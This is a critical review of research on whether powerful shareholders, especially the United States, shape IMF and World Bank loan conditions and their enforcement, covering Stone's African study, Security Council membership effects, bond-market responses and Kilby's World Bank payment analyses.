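If the IMF enforced its conditions as written, a country's economic performance should predict both when it lost access to IMF money and when it regained it. Stone looked for these effects and says he gave the economic variables the benefit of any doubt. Inflation and the growth of domestic credit, which are central to IMF programs, did not predict when countries lost or regained access. This surprised him because both had been good predictors in other regions.

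Currency reserves are among the most common performance criteria. When a country's reserves fell sharply, the IMF was more likely to suspend its program. But once Stone controlled for the country's short-term debt, the fall in reserves did not help predict how long the suspension lasted. He concludes that the IMF followed technical rules when it suspended programs, but that the terms for resuming them were political.

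The contrast is suggestive but weaker than Stone makes it sound. The link between reserves and suspensions is significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than researchers usually accept. Falling reserves were also associated with longer punishments, as expected under rule-based enforcement, but that estimate was not statistically significant. The difference between a result that barely passes a significance test and one that fails it can easily be due to chance.

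Measurement error could also explain part of the contrast. Commonwealth membership is easy to verify, but African economic statistics from the 1990s were poor and full of gaps. Errors in a variable usually make its effect look smaller, so the comparison was biased against the economic explanations. Stone replies that his figures came from the IMF and were the ones its staff used to judge compliance, but that cannot be true of the figures he had to estimate.

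Stone also had no measure of structural reforms, such as privatizing a state company. IMF researchers he cites found that countries missed structural conditions more often than economic targets, although the IMF was less likely to suspend a program over them. The IMF may still have required overdue reforms before it resumed lending. The length of a suspension would then depend partly on conditions missing from Stone's data, and countries with patrons would look favored if they happened to carry out those reforms sooner.

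Domestic politics also affected how long suspensions lasted. Governments that were likely to fall had longer suspensions, probably because they had little reason to make sacrifices that would bring benefits only later. After controlling for foreign patrons and economic policy, Stone also found that the IMF punished far-right governments at least four months longer than far-left ones. He thinks the IMF pushed far-right governments harder because they were more willing to reform. If so, the IMF adjusted its demands to what it could get from each borrower, even when no patron was involved.

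### Whether suspensions toppled governments

Stone compared countries in good and bad standing with the IMF and found no evidence that losing access to IMF money made a coup attempt more likely. Coups were common in the region, with 71 attempts in 11 years, 25 of them successful, and patrons often defend leniency by arguing that cutting off money could bring down a friendly government. Stone argues that his finding removes this most compelling reason for not enforcing the conditions.

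His estimate does not justify such a firm conclusion, because it is consistent with a suspension either cutting the risk of a coup attempt almost in half or more than doubling it.

Suspensions were associated with shorter-lived cabinets, meaning governments that could fall without violence. A cabinet with an IMF program in good standing lasted at least four months longer than one without, and the best estimate was more than a year longer. Stone sees this as a strong incentive for governments to comply and a reason for patrons to get payments restarted. Part of the difference may arise because stable governments find it easier to meet their targets.

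### Whether patrons encourage broken promises

If Stone's model is right, governments that expect only a short suspension should also lose their good standing sooner. The African data support this prediction for American aid. Stone estimates, with 95 percent confidence, that a country with no American aid would stay in good standing at least nine months longer than Egypt did when its aid was at its peak.

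African countries that received heavy American aid had shorter program suspensions, but their programs also went off track sooner. This helps to rule out the possibility that their suspensions were shorter because they were more committed to reform. Stone says that American policy in Africa during the 1990s had more to do with economic reform and democracy than with security, so the United States may have given more aid to governments that were serious about reform. Such governments would get their programs back on track quickly, but they should also have kept them on track for longer to begin with.

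Recipients of American aid may have broken their programs sooner because aid itself is harmful, as some economists had already argued, and not because of interference at the IMF. Aid might, for example, allow a government to put off collecting taxes. Stone points out that aid from France, Britain and other rich countries had no such effect, so anyone who blames aid must explain why only American aid does damage. One possible reason is that no other donor gave any African country as much as the United States gave Egypt.

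The evidence for the prediction was weaker for the other patrons. Members of the franc zone and the Commonwealth had much shorter suspensions, so they too should have lost their good standing sooner, but Stone found no significant difference. The four measures of closeness to France all had effects in the expected direction, but even together they were not significant at the usual level. Stone says in the body of the article that these results "cannot be counted as strong evidence for the theory", but his conclusion states that countries close to the United States or France had their programs interrupted more often, which the data do not really support for France.

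### Egypt in the early 1990s

According to Posusney's *Economic Impact of the Crisis in Egypt* (1991), Egypt was short of foreign currency, behind on its debts and finding new loans harder to get when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The crisis threatened to make these problems worse by cutting off the money that Egyptians working abroad sent home.

Many governments helped Egypt because it supported the coalition against Iraq. According to Posusney, Egypt had reportedly received $1.5 billion from Saudi Arabia and $600 million from the United Arab Emirates by January 1991. Germany promised a grant and a cheap loan, and agreed to release $365 million in project loans it had blocked over Egypt's unpaid debts. Japan offered $2 billion to Egypt, Turkey and Jordan together. The United States had not directly increased its aid, but it was paying a larger share in cash.

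According to Stone, Egypt's importance in the Middle East earned it "extraordinary debt relief and virtual immunity from IMF conditionality" during this period. An article from the Carnegie Endowment describes the IMF's dealings with President Hosni Mubarak as compensation for supporting the coalition. Steinwand and Stone list Egypt among the countries that got IMF support in the 1990s without meeting the technical criteria because they mattered to American foreign policy.

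Debt relief and leniency from the IMF do not always go together, because Western governments can forgive their own loans without asking the IMF to ignore its conditions. Poland, like Egypt, received unusually generous debt relief in 1991, but the IMF still withheld its money for well over a year. If Stone is right about Egypt, it received both debt relief and IMF leniency at the same time.

Stone's account of Egypt is hard to reconcile with one of his own findings. In his model, frequent short suspensions happen only to important countries that the IMF can still punish. He describes Egypt as almost immune from conditions, yet he also uses it as his example of a country with short spells in good standing. Both descriptions can be right only if the IMF occasionally suspended Egypt's access and the suspensions did Egypt very little harm.

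### Staff or member states

Stone designed the African study partly to test his explanation of weak enforcement against Vaubel's. Vaubel blamed the IMF's staff, and if he was right, enforcement should be strictest in the countries that powerful member states care about. It should be weakest there if, as Stone argued, those member states are to blame.

The IMF enforced its loan conditions in Africa least strictly for countries with close ties to the United States, France or Britain. Stone's explanation predicts this pattern, but Vaubel's, that IMF staff want to lend more, cannot account for it. The patterns of influence also differed by patron in ways that are hard to attribute to the staff, since that motive would give them no reason to favor countries that vote with France over those that vote with the United States.

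Stone says his results reject Vaubel's hypothesis, but this claim goes a little too far. He compared countries with each other, so his results cannot reveal leniency that every country enjoys. If IMF staff were too eager to lend everywhere, all suspensions would be too short, and countries with patrons would still have the shortest. Vaubel's prediction is also hard to test in Africa, because governments are likely to watch the IMF most closely where a crisis could spread through the world financial system, and hardly any African country was in that position.

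The IMF's internal papers could provide more direct evidence. Momani (2004), in *American Politicization of the International Monetary Fund*, argues that politics has affected an agreement when the IMF repeatedly disregards its own staff's recommendations. The papers should show staff asking for strict terms and being overruled if member states are responsible for leniency, or staff proposing the lenient terms themselves if Vaubel is right. This test is imperfect because staff who expect to be overruled may not ask for strict terms.

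Stone wants the IMF to be as independent as many central banks. That would help limit interference by large shareholders, but it would also give the staff more freedom to lend if they are too eager to do so. Steinwand and Stone's later review found evidence that both the large shareholders and the IMF's interests as an organization affect its lending. An independent IMF would therefore still need oversight.

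### Later studies

Studies of program interruptions in larger groups of countries only partly agree with Stone's results. *Investor Responses to IMF Program Suspensions* (Edwards 2005) covers 106 developing countries that entered IMF programs between 1979 and 1995. According to Steinwand and Stone, Edwards found that countries with more American aid were less likely to have their programs interrupted, and the political scientist Grigore Pop-Eleches found the same for countries that voted with the United States at the UN.

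As Steinwand and Stone say, both studies support the idea of American influence, since a patron can prevent a suspension as well as shorten one. The economist Christopher Kilby found a comparable advantage in World Bank payments to countries aligned with the United States. But both studies are hard to reconcile with Stone's claim that favored countries suffer more interruptions because they break more promises. Edwards also corrected for the fact that countries in IMF programs are not a random sample, which Stone's African study did not do. The evidence that patrons obtain better treatment for their clients is therefore stronger than the evidence that this treatment makes borrowers behave worse.

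Reinsberg and colleagues found no sign of American influence on whether IMF programs collapsed. Of the 668 programs they studied, from 1980 to 2009, compliance problems interrupted 371, and 241 of those never resumed. Voting with the United States, a temporary seat on the UN Security Council, debts to banks in the largest rich countries and total aid per person did not predict which programs ended for good. Low and falling reserves did, as did a larger number of conditions at the start.

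One explanation for the suspensions is the way the IMF writes its programs. The department that deals with a country drafts the program, and other departments then add conditions they care about, with little regard for what the country can manage. In a survey by the IMF's own evaluators, staff said that the internal system "rewarded toughness more than realism". One former head of an IMF country team told researchers that a program's failure did little harm to anyone's reputation. On this account, the staff are at fault for making programs too demanding on paper, which is almost the reverse of the fault Vaubel described. Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis, in *Compliance, defiance, and the dependency trap*, later extended the data to 763 programs and found that structural reforms in particular made interruptions more likely.

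Overloaded programs could explain why so many African governments broke their promises, but not why the IMF took so much longer to forgive some governments than others, unless countries with patrons also had easier programs. Andresen (2021), in *Essays on lending by the International Monetary Fund*, found that temporary members of the Security Council carried out a slightly larger share of their conditions than other countries, though the difference was not statistically significant. Even a clear difference would be ambiguous, since a country can carry out a larger share because it tried harder or because the IMF asked for less.

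None of these studies repeats Stone's main test, which concerns how long a suspension lasts. Reinsberg and colleagues count a program that never resumes as a failure, but in Stone's data the punishment can end when the IMF approves a new loan. Some of the short punishments he measures may therefore reflect quick approval of the next program, and the evidence that large shareholders influence the IMF is strongest for approvals. Stone's data are public, so other researchers can check how much his result for American aid depends on Egypt.

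## IMF conditions for temporary members of the UN Security Council

Much of the evidence so far measures a country's importance by the American aid it received. But countries that get a lot of aid differ from others in many ways, and some of those differences may be good reasons for the IMF to ask less of them. A better test would use an event that temporarily makes a country more valuable to the IMF's large shareholders without changing its economy, and election to the United Nations Security Council comes close to meeting that standard.

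The Council can impose sanctions and authorize the use of force. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States sit on it permanently and hold vetoes. The UN General Assembly elects ten temporary members, five each year, for two-year terms. A resolution needs nine votes, so even when all five permanent members support it, at least four temporary members must too. A poor country may care much more about an IMF loan than about the border between Iraq and Kuwait, and several of the governments that want its vote are also the IMF's largest shareholders.

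The United States seems to reward temporary members with its own aid. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2006), in *Does Membership on the UN Security Council Influence IMF Decisions?*, cite a study by Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker in which American aid to a country rose by an average of 54 percent when it joined the Council.

### How countries get their seats

The test works only if countries do not win seats because of their economic troubles or close ties to the United States. Much of the timing depends on regional custom. Each region has a fixed number of seats and usually agrees on its candidates in advance, so only about a fifth of the elections are competitive. In June 2025, five countries ran unopposed for five seats, according to Security Council Report's *Monthly Forecast June 2025* (2025). In the more competitive 2026 election, Kyrgyzstan beat the Philippines and Germany unexpectedly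 lost to Austria and Portugal, according to CIVICUS's *UN Security Council*.

African countries mostly take turns on the Security Council. In Asia and Latin America, the regional powers, Japan and Brazil, win seats most often, and Eastern Europe has followed no clear pattern since the Cold War. In *Small States at the IMF*, a recent working paper about seats on the IMF's own board, Luongo argues that a rotation fixed in advance makes a fair comparison possible, whereas competitive elections may favor countries that are powerful, needy or close to powerful states. By that standard, the African seats provide the best evidence.

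The two-year term limit also helps because a country cannot keep its seat by staying friendly with the United States, and its value to the major powers drops on a known date.

### Easier access to loans

In a 2006 study of 191 countries from 1951 to 2004, Dreher and colleagues found that a temporary seat raised the probability of an IMF program by about 20 percent but did not lead to larger loans. The higher probability held after they accounted for economic conditions, domestic politics and lasting differences between countries.

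Tanzania, for example, ran for a seat on the Security Council in the fall of 1974 and received two IMF loans without policy conditions in 1974 and 1975. In August 1975 the IMF agreed to a third loan, which required little more than a limit on public-sector borrowing. That year Tanzania voted with the United States, Japan, Britain and France on every resolution that passed. In 1976 it supported resolutions against South Africa and Indonesia on which the United States abstained, and the IMF never paid out the third loan.

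The first two loans came from a special oil facility that attached almost no conditions for any borrower, and the IMF may have had other reasons for not paying out the third. So this may not have been a bargain that broke down, although it looks like one. Cases like this are mainly useful for showing what to look for in a larger set of loans.

### About 30 percent fewer conditions

Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2015), in *Politics and IMF Conditionality*, studied loan terms using IMF records of up to 314 arrangements with 101 countries between 1992 and 2008. The IMF counts a target again each time it checks that target, so they divided the total number of conditions in each program by the number of quarters it lasted. The average was about eight conditions per quarter. They treated a country as a Security Council member from the year of its election, because governments often know the winner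 beforehand.

IMF programs had an average of 6.6 conditions for Council members and 8.3 for other borrowers. That gap could arise because different kinds of countries win seats, so Dreher and colleagues compared each country's programs with its own programs at other times. This removes the effect of a country's unchanging characteristics, such as its location or a long-standing alliance. They also controlled for foreign debt, currency reserves, the trade balance, investment, recent elections and the length of the program.

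The analysis also controls for American aid and the size of the IMF loan. A country that gets extra American aid because of its seat may need a smaller IMF loan, which may come with fewer conditions. Council members still received fewer conditions with these controls included. The main estimate is about two and a half fewer conditions, or roughly 30 percent.

The estimate varies with the statistical method. The ranges below follow from the published coefficients.

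| Method | Controls | Fewer conditions for members | Range at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | Program length only | 2.4 | 4.9 fewer to 0.1 more |
| Ordinary regression | All | 3.3 | 6.7 fewer to no difference |
| Weighted regression | Program length only | 1.3 | 2.5 fewer to almost no difference |
| Weighted regression | All | 2.1 | 3.1 fewer to 1.1 fewer |
| Weighted regression | Only those with clear effects | 2.9 | 3.1 fewer to 2.7 fewer |

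The estimated effect has the same direction in every version, which is reassuring. But only 18 of the 314 programs belonged to Council members, so the narrow range in the last row is hard to believe. The weighted method relies most on countries whose number of conditions varies little, and it estimates that variation from about three programs per country, which can make the results look more certain than they are.

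The 2013 working-paper version reports that temporary members received 33 to 39 percent fewer conditions in the model with all the controls, but its results table gives that range for the model with only a few. With all the controls, the range is about 13 to 38 percent. It seems fairly safe to conclude that temporary members received fewer conditions, but not that the reduction was as large as a third.

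Half of the 18 programs went to African countries, which take turns holding a seat, so the timing depends less on need there than in other regions. The result was also more robust for the IMF's low-interest loans to poor countries than for its ordinary loans, where it disappeared in the smaller sample with complete economic data.

Temporary members faced fewer prior actions than other borrowers. They also seem to have faced fewer performance criteria, though this result was not significant with all the controls. The reductions were clearest for conditions on debt, the balance of payments, credit to the government and prices. Members had more conditions only in the public sector. Dreher and colleagues suggest that governments accept these conditions because it is easier to disguise a failure to meet them. But they tested 16 policy areas, so one odd result could well be due to chance.

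Kenya's program that began in 1996, the year it was elected to the Council, was one of the lightest in the data. It averaged two conditions per quarter, compared with 3.75 to 5.25 in Kenya's other three programs. During its term, Kenya voted with the United States, Britain and France on 126 of 127 resolutions, and those three countries were divided on the other one.

It is unclear whether Kenya received easier terms because of its Council seat. It signed the program in March and won the seat in October, so the IMF's shareholders would have had to reward it in advance. The program had only 24 recorded conditions over three years, 13 of them performance criteria. The IMF normally checks performance criteria every quarter and counts them each time, so the low figure may mean that it held few reviews. This problem could affect the method more widely. If favored countries' programs are interrupted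 more often, as Stone argues, some of the reduction in conditions may come from missed reviews rather than easier terms.

That objection does not apply to prior actions at the start of a program, such as those in Zimbabwe's 1992 program. Zimbabwe was on the Council while it negotiated with the IMF, and the journalist John Pilger reported that the United States threatened it with extra IMF conditions if it voted against American wishes on Iraq. Zimbabwe supported the two main resolutions on Iraq, one in late summer and one in autumn. Its IMF program began between the two votes, with two prior actions instead of the usual eight or so. John Bolton, then the American official responsible for relations with the UN, recalled political pressure over such votes but did not recall using the IMF to apply it.

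### When the United States intervenes

A Council seat makes a country useful for two years, but some countries matter to the United States for much longer. In *The Scope of IMF Conditionality*, Stone (2008) proposes a theory, which he calls informal governance, to explain when the United States uses its influence on their behalf.

In this account, the IMF has two sets of rules. The formal rules give every member a say and leave most decisions about loan conditions to the staff. This suits the large shareholders, who broadly agree on what the IMF should promote, including sound budgets and open markets. The informal rules let the United States take temporary control when it has an urgent interest in a country. Other governments tolerate this because they want the United States to keep working through the IMF. Their tolerance has limits, and each intervention makes the IMF's conditions less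 credible.

The IMF's handling of information gives the United States an advantage. Board members do not see the confidential instructions that negotiators take to a country, or the reports they write when they return. But the American director routinely interviewed the heads of missions to Latin America before and after their trips, according to Stone, and senior US Treasury officials were closely involved in the negotiations with Mexico, Russia, Indonesia and Korea. Few other governments have the staff or the contacts to do the same.

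The theory predicts that American influence will reduce a borrower's conditions only if the country is important to the United States and badly needs the money. A government that can borrow elsewhere has little reason to ask the United States for help. Stone tested this on 96 countries between 1992 and 2002. He sorted their conditions into 19 categories, such as bank reform and limits on foreign debt, and counted how many the IMF checked at each review. The average was about six. He left out prior actions, so the conditions he counted only partly overlap with those in the Council study.

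Countries that received more American aid had narrower programs, but only if they were at least as financially vulnerable as the average borrower. Stone measured vulnerability by debt payments, short-term debt and dependence on trade. For a highly vulnerable country with a capable government, a large increase in American aid (one standard deviation) reduced the number of categories of conditions by a third. Aid recipients with low vulnerability and weak governments got programs about 20 percent broader, though few borrowers fit that description.

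Among countries that received no American aid, vulnerability did not affect the conditions the IMF imposed. The IMF therefore does not seem to have used their desperation to impose more conditions, contrary to Vaubel's theory that the institution is eager to expand. It also accommodated domestic politics. More democratic countries had narrower programs, and each additional party in a governing coalition reduced the number of categories of conditions by about 2 percent. Many light programs were therefore not favors from Washington.

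Stone thinks a hidden difference between aid recipients and other countries could not easily explain the pattern, because it would have to matter only when the country was vulnerable. This argument is good but not decisive, because he compared different countries with each other rather than the same country over time, and a few very large recipients such as Egypt probably account for much of the variation in aid.

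Dreher and colleagues found no consistent link between American aid and the number of IMF conditions. This does not rule out an effect confined to vulnerable countries, which could disappear in an average over all borrowers.

### Weighing conditions instead of counting them

A long list of conditions does not guarantee a rigorous program. A government may find ten minor reporting requirements easier to accept than one deep budget cut, and Ukraine's 1998 program, which contained 227 prior actions and performance criteria, came just before a financial collapse. Stone's categories avoid counting several conditions on the same subject separately, but they do not measure how demanding any of the conditions were. The Council study does not measure this either, as it acknowledges.

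Copelovitch and Powers (2021), in *Do We Really Know What We Think We Know About the Politics*, gave conditions different weights when counting them for IMF programs between 1980 and 2014. In most of their models, Council members had about nine fewer weighted conditions than other borrowers. The difference shrank to about six and was no longer statistically significant when they measured closeness to powerful states by shared treaties, which also left them with fewer programs. A weighted count does not measure how hard a particular target was to meet, but the result suggests that members were not simply exchanging many small conditions for a few binding ones.

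Copelovitch and Powers found no sign that a Council seat helped a country get a new program, contrary to the 2006 study. They looked for new programs in the year after each year of membership, while the earlier study measured participation in programs, so timing may explain part of the disagreement. Even so, their result makes the earlier finding about access to programs less certain.

They argue mainly against the belief that the United States dominates IMF lending. Countries closer to the United States in their UN votes or treaty commitments had fewer weighted conditions. But countries whose treaty commitments were further from America's were more likely to start a program, and their programs were larger. These results are stronger evidence of political influence over the terms of a loan than over who gets one. Steinwand and Stone's earlier review reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

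American interests are also difficult to separate from those of the other large shareholders. Between 1983 and 2003, the five largest shareholders' closeness to borrowers, measured by UN votes, was highly correlated (0.75 to 0.94). When their interests diverged, the United States did not always get its way. In 1989, British and German opposition delayed an increase in Mexico's IMF loan that the United States strongly supported. This counts against Stone's claim that the United States can take control when it cares enough. It matters less for the Council studies, whose argument requires only that some of the IMF's large shareholders value a Council member's vote.

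### Banks and shared beliefs

Shareholder governments may also want to protect their own banks. If a borrower owes a lot to American or European banks, an IMF loan helps it keep paying them. The political scientist Mark Copelovitch found that countries with larger debts to banks in the five main financial centers got IMF loans with fewer conditions. Stone found this only for American banks.

Another explanation comes from the political scientist Stephen Nelson, who has argued that governments get better terms when their economic officials share the IMF staff's beliefs, because the staff then trust them to reform without detailed instructions. This could be sensible flexibility or another kind of favoritism.

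Either explanation could account for some of the advantage that Stone attributes to American aid, but the Council result is harder to explain this way. Election to the Council does not normally change a country's bank debts or its finance minister's education. These factors could explain the result only if governments tended to win seats just as they were borrowing more from foreign banks or appointing new economic teams, which seems unlikely where countries take turns holding a seat.

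### What easier terms cost the borrower

Fewer conditions might not harm a borrower, and might even help it, if the IMF's usual conditions are excessive. But there is some reason for concern, because the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith found in 2010 that countries' economies grew more slowly during their temporary membership of the Council.

Dreher and colleagues describe the dispute that followed. Omar Bashir and Darren Lim objected that some of the worst performers had received no obvious increase in aid, and suggested that a seat had instead let governments avoid economic adjustment. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith replied that the problem was "easy" money, given without proper conditions. Dreher and two other colleagues then found that aid promised to a country during its term did less for growth than other aid.

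These studies' findings are consistent with one another, but none shows that the missing IMF conditions caused the slower growth. Growth may also have slowed because donors who wanted a vote chose worse projects or gave money to worse governments. Dreher and colleagues only presume that light conditions were to blame, and they caution that their findings do not show that the IMF's usual conditions are the right ones.

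Bond markets provide a more direct test because investors can react as soon as the IMF announces a loan. In *Mixed Signals*, Chapman, Fang and colleagues (2015) studied interest rates on short-term government bonds in 66 countries from 1992 to 2002. They expected a large loan to reassure investors by making default less likely in the short run, and conditions to reassure them about the longer run. But asking for a loan also reveals that a government is in trouble. And if the borrower has a powerful patron, investors may doubt that the IMF will enforce its conditions.

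The results broadly matched these expectations. Each additional type of condition lowered interest rates by about 1.2 percentage points. With loan size and conditions held constant, rates rose when the IMF announced a program, and they rose more for countries closer to the United States. A one-standard-deviation increase in the similarity of a country's UN votes to America's added just under 5 percentage points. Countries closer to the United States paid higher rates even without a new program, as one would expect if investors thought these countries could always get a lenient rescue later.

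This fits Stone's model, which predicts that investors charge important borrowers more, although some investors in Russia apparently held on in the hope of another bailout. Both reactions are reasonable, because an investor who will sell within a month may care only about the next bailout, while one who must wait longer must also consider whether the government will ever collect its taxes.

Chapman and colleagues use the July 1998 loan to Russia to show how the effects combine. They estimate that about a quarter of the loan was due to Russia's debts to American banks. That part of the loan lowered Russian interest rates by 54 points, but the same debts raised rates by 58 points because investors expected weak enforcement. The announcement added another 15 points. They call the total increase of 19 points the net effect of political influence, but 15 of those points would apply to any new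 program, so the banks' influence accounts for only about 4.

Taking these sizes literally would be a mistake, because in the same model an additional loan of roughly $2 billion lowers interest rates by 44 percentage points, more than most governments pay. The method also requires a factor that affects the terms of a loan but has no separate effect on interest rates. One of the factors chosen was how much a country had already borrowed from the IMF relative to its quota. Heavy borrowing limits the size of the next loan, but it might also worry investors directly.

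When Chapman and colleagues allowed for that possibility, the effects of conditions, alliances and UN votes remained, but the effects of loan size and debts to American banks changed direction. The Russian calculation depends on the two effects that changed. The evidence that investors value IMF conditions and charge more to governments that vote with Washington is therefore stronger than the evidence about banks.

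## World Bank payments to countries aligned with the United States

The World Bank has often paid governments that had not done what they promised, although it ought to be harder to politicize than the IMF. The Bank lends steadily and mostly for projects, while the IMF steps in during crises that may endanger banks in rich countries. The economist Ravi Kanbur cited Zaire and Senegal, which kept receiving Bank money in the 1980s and early 1990s although they continually failed to comply with its conditions. He asked how anyone could explain this except by pressure from the United States and France.

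Zaire and Senegal had structural adjustment loans, an early kind of policy loan that usually came in several tranches. In *The political economy of conditionality*, Kilby (2009) tested Kanbur's suggestion for the United States on 97 countries that had such loans between 1984 and 2005.

### Judging compliance from a distance

A direct test would compare each scheduled tranche with what the Bank paid, and each condition with what the government did, but the Bank did not publish most of this information. Kilby instead compared everything the Bank paid a country in a given year, including money for projects, with the total the Bank had committed. He used inflation and changes in the official exchange rate as proxies for compliance, because adjustment loans typically required smaller budget deficits, which tend to lower inflation, and often required the government to devalue its currency.

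Kilby measures friendship with the United States by votes in the UN General Assembly. Each year the State Department lists the votes it considers important. Kilby counts a country as a US friend if, in the previous year, it sided with the United States more often on those votes than on UN votes in general. A country that usually votes against the United States can therefore still count as a friend if it does so less often on the important votes.

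Both measures are crude. Kilby never observes whether a government kept a particular promise, and inflation can rise because of a drought or an oil shock. Each observation is one country in one year, and his definition counts 87 percent of the 1,098 observations as friends. That leaves only about 140 for judging how the Bank treats other countries.

The core of his model looks like this, leaving out the exchange rate and a few other terms:

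log(payments) = a × log(commitments) + b × inflation + c × (friend × inflation)

"Friend" equals 1 for a friend and 0 for any other country. The last term is therefore zero for non-friends, so the effect of inflation on payments is b for them and b + c for friends. The product of the two variables, called an interaction term, lets the effect of inflation differ between the two groups. If the Bank punishes inflation, b should be negative. If it excuses friends completely, c should be positive and just large enough to cancel b.

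That is almost exactly what the 2008 working-paper version found, and the figures below come from it.

| | Non-friends | Friends |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of inflation on log payments | −0.716 | −0.009 |
| Payments when inflation is 20 percentage points higher | About $16 million lower | No detectable change |
| Effect of devaluation on log payments | 0.131 | −0.002 |

For a country receiving a typical $119 million a year, the $16 million is a cut of about 13 percent. Non-friends also received less when they failed to devalue, but devaluation made no difference for friends.

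High inflation might slow World Bank payments in ways unrelated to loan conditions, for example by disrupting construction. Kilby therefore ran the same analysis on 989 observations of countries without an adjustment loan, where the Bank was paying only for projects. The pattern disappeared in this sample, where inflation had no significant effect on payments to non-friends, and friends with higher inflation received slightly less. This makes it more likely that the original result reflects the enforcement of reform conditions.

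Extreme inflation is a more serious problem for the result. The working paper describes average inflation as similar in the two groups, but its average for friends counts every non-friend as a zero. The corrected averages are about 38 percent for friends and 16 percent for non-friends, and the highest rate, over 3,000 percent in 1989, was in Argentina, a friend. The Bank cannot keep cutting payments in proportion as inflation rises from 300 to 3,000 percent, so a few such cases could make it look indifferent to inflation among friends. When Kilby dropped 30 extreme observations, friends appeared to lose some money as inflation rose, but only about a sixth as much as non-friends. Much of the gap therefore remains, but it is probably too strong to say that the Bank did not enforce its conditions on friends at all.

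The summary of the published version says that payments were "less dependent on macroeconomic performance" in aligned countries, whereas the working paper said that the Bank enforced its conditions more vigorously in other countries. The newer, more cautious wording is better because aligned countries might have received easier conditions and met them. Kilby doubted that the conditions could differ enough to explain the whole result, but he had no data on them.

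### Payments before elections

Kersting and Kilby (2014), in *With a Little Help from My Friends*, used the timing of elections to look for favoritism in 5,367 World Bank investment projects approved between 1984 and 2010. They measured how many months each project took to receive a quarter of its money, and whether a competitive election for the country's leadership was less than a year away during that time.

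| Government's UN voting | No election approaching | Election approaching |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the United States | 32.7 months | 30.4 months |
| Far from the United States | 39.6 months | 41.9 months |

The first column proves little, because governments that vote with the United States may be better at managing projects. But better management would make their projects faster at all times, and they are especially fast before elections. Governments pressing harder for money before elections can't fully explain the pattern either, because governments not aligned with the United States would do the same, and their payments slowed down.

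The differences are modest, a little over two months on a wait of about three years. Kersting and Kilby found similar results when they left out elections held early or late, and when they separated countries with IMF programs from those without. They found no such effect before uncompetitive elections, where extra money could not change the outcome, but there were only 13 of those. The pattern also held for UN votes that the State Department had not called important. This suggests that the Bank's payments favored governments with views similar to those of the United States, rather than rewarding particular votes.

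Projects carry few policy conditions, so most of this evidence shows favoritism in general rather than lax enforcement. Policy loans do carry such conditions, but elections made no difference to their payment. Kersting and Kilby point out that these loans pay out quickly anyway and may embarrass a government in front of its voters. Still, a government much closer to the United States (by two standard deviations) received three-quarters of a policy loan about five months sooner, when the average was 15 and a half months. Only the later payments came faster, and in the older loans these depended on whether the government had met its targets.

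### Staff who want to lend and donors who want to help

Before Kilby, economists mostly explained lax enforcement without mentioning powerful governments. One explanation is that World Bank staff are under pressure to meet lending targets, and a loan officer who stops a payment may harm their own career as well as the program. A second is defensive lending, in which the Bank lends new money so that the borrower can repay old loans. A third is the Samaritan's dilemma. A donor that cares about poor people would rather help them than punish their government, whatever the government has done. The government knows this, so it has less reason to reform.

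All of these could make the Bank lenient, but they do not explain why it would be more lenient toward countries that vote with the United States. It might treat those countries more leniently if they were poorer, or more often at war or hit by disasters. Kilby added measures of income, population, democracy, conflict and deaths in natural disasters, and the gap between friends and non-friends hardly changed. Of these measures, only a recent war was linked to payments, and only marginally. He sees little support in this for the Samaritan's dilemma.

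Kilby's data provide much less evidence on the other two explanations. He had no measure of the pressure on staff, and did not test whether countries that owed the Bank more received gentler treatment. Like Stone's African study, his would miss any leniency that all borrowers received. But the study shows that the Bank could enforce its conditions when the borrower was not aligned with the United States, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its staff will always pay.

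In an earlier study of about 200 adjustment programs, the economist Jakob Svensson found that the World Bank's payments did not depend on whether governments had reformed. Kilby also found no significant link between inflation and payments when he analyzed all countries together. Friends of the United States made up 87 percent of his observations, so the average mostly described them. Svensson may have found no link for the same reason, since the Bank can appear never to enforce its conditions when it enforces them against only a few countries.

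Linking staff promotions to results would reduce the pressure to lend, but it would not stop finance ministries from intervening. Kilby therefore suggests considering changes in how member governments control the Bank, such as ending the custom by which the United States chooses the Bank's president.

### Fewer conditions without a phone call

American influence may not require a direct request to the Bank, however. In its 2005 financial year the Bank replaced adjustment loans with development policy loans, which now rely on prior actions. It rarely waives these, so political favors have to come earlier, when staff and the borrowing government decide what the actions will be.

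Clark and Dolan (2020), in *Pleasing the Principal*, used the Bank's database to count the conditions, called prior actions, in 595 policy loans approved between 2005 and 2018. They compared each country with itself as its UN votes moved toward or away from those of the United States. Moving from the closest position in the data to the most distant raised the number of conditions by about 30 percent and the number of policy areas they covered by about 60 percent. A more ordinary shift of one standard deviation raised the number of conditions by only 5 percent, less than half a condition on a typical loan.

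The result for the number of conditions is somewhat fragile. Clark and Dolan used estimates to fill gaps in many borrowers' economic statistics. When they instead dropped the incomplete cases, which made up more than 40 percent of the total, only the effect on the number of policy areas remained significant. The same happened when they allowed for differences between years.

Clark and Dolan's evidence suggests that the favoritism does not come from governments trading votes for easier loans. Such trades should help countries most when their votes are most valuable, but temporary members of the Security Council, who got lighter conditions from the IMF, got no detectable reduction from the Bank. American aid made no difference either. Clark and Dolan also interviewed current and former Bank officials, and none could remember asking anyone to weaken a loan's conditions or being asked to do so.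 An official who had represented the United States on the boards of both institutions recalled that ambassadors sometimes got in touch about a pending IMF agreement, but could not recall any country asking for easier conditions at the Bank.

Clark and Dolan conclude that the Bank's staff act on their own initiative when they ask for fewer reforms from countries aligned with the United States. Staff know that the Bank's fund for the poorest countries depends on pledges that donors make every three years, and that the US Congress is suspicious of policy loans, so they have reason to be strict with countries that Congress dislikes. They may also share American views about which governments are responsible. The Bank is in Washington, and Americans made up a quarter of its staff between 2006 and 2015. The officials thought it plausible that staff would rush a loan for a favored borrower, which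 would leave room for fewer reforms. Kilby (2011) had already found that the Bank spent less time preparing projects for countries that voted with the United States.

This account is plausible, but it rests mostly on the lack of evidence for deals between governments. Few people were interviewed, and any who had traded favors might not say so. The officials were also surprised by the main finding and struggled to explain it. Clark and Dolan take this as a sign that the bias is unconscious, but it could equally mean that the bias is small. One interviewee doubted that staff looked up UN voting records at all, saying "it's hard to imagine them being that organized."

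If the account is right, it partly resolves the dispute between Stone and Vaubel over whether member governments or staff are to blame for leniency. Staff would be making the concessions, but for the sake of a member government that had not asked for them. Rules against government interference would then achieve little, since the government would not have interfered.

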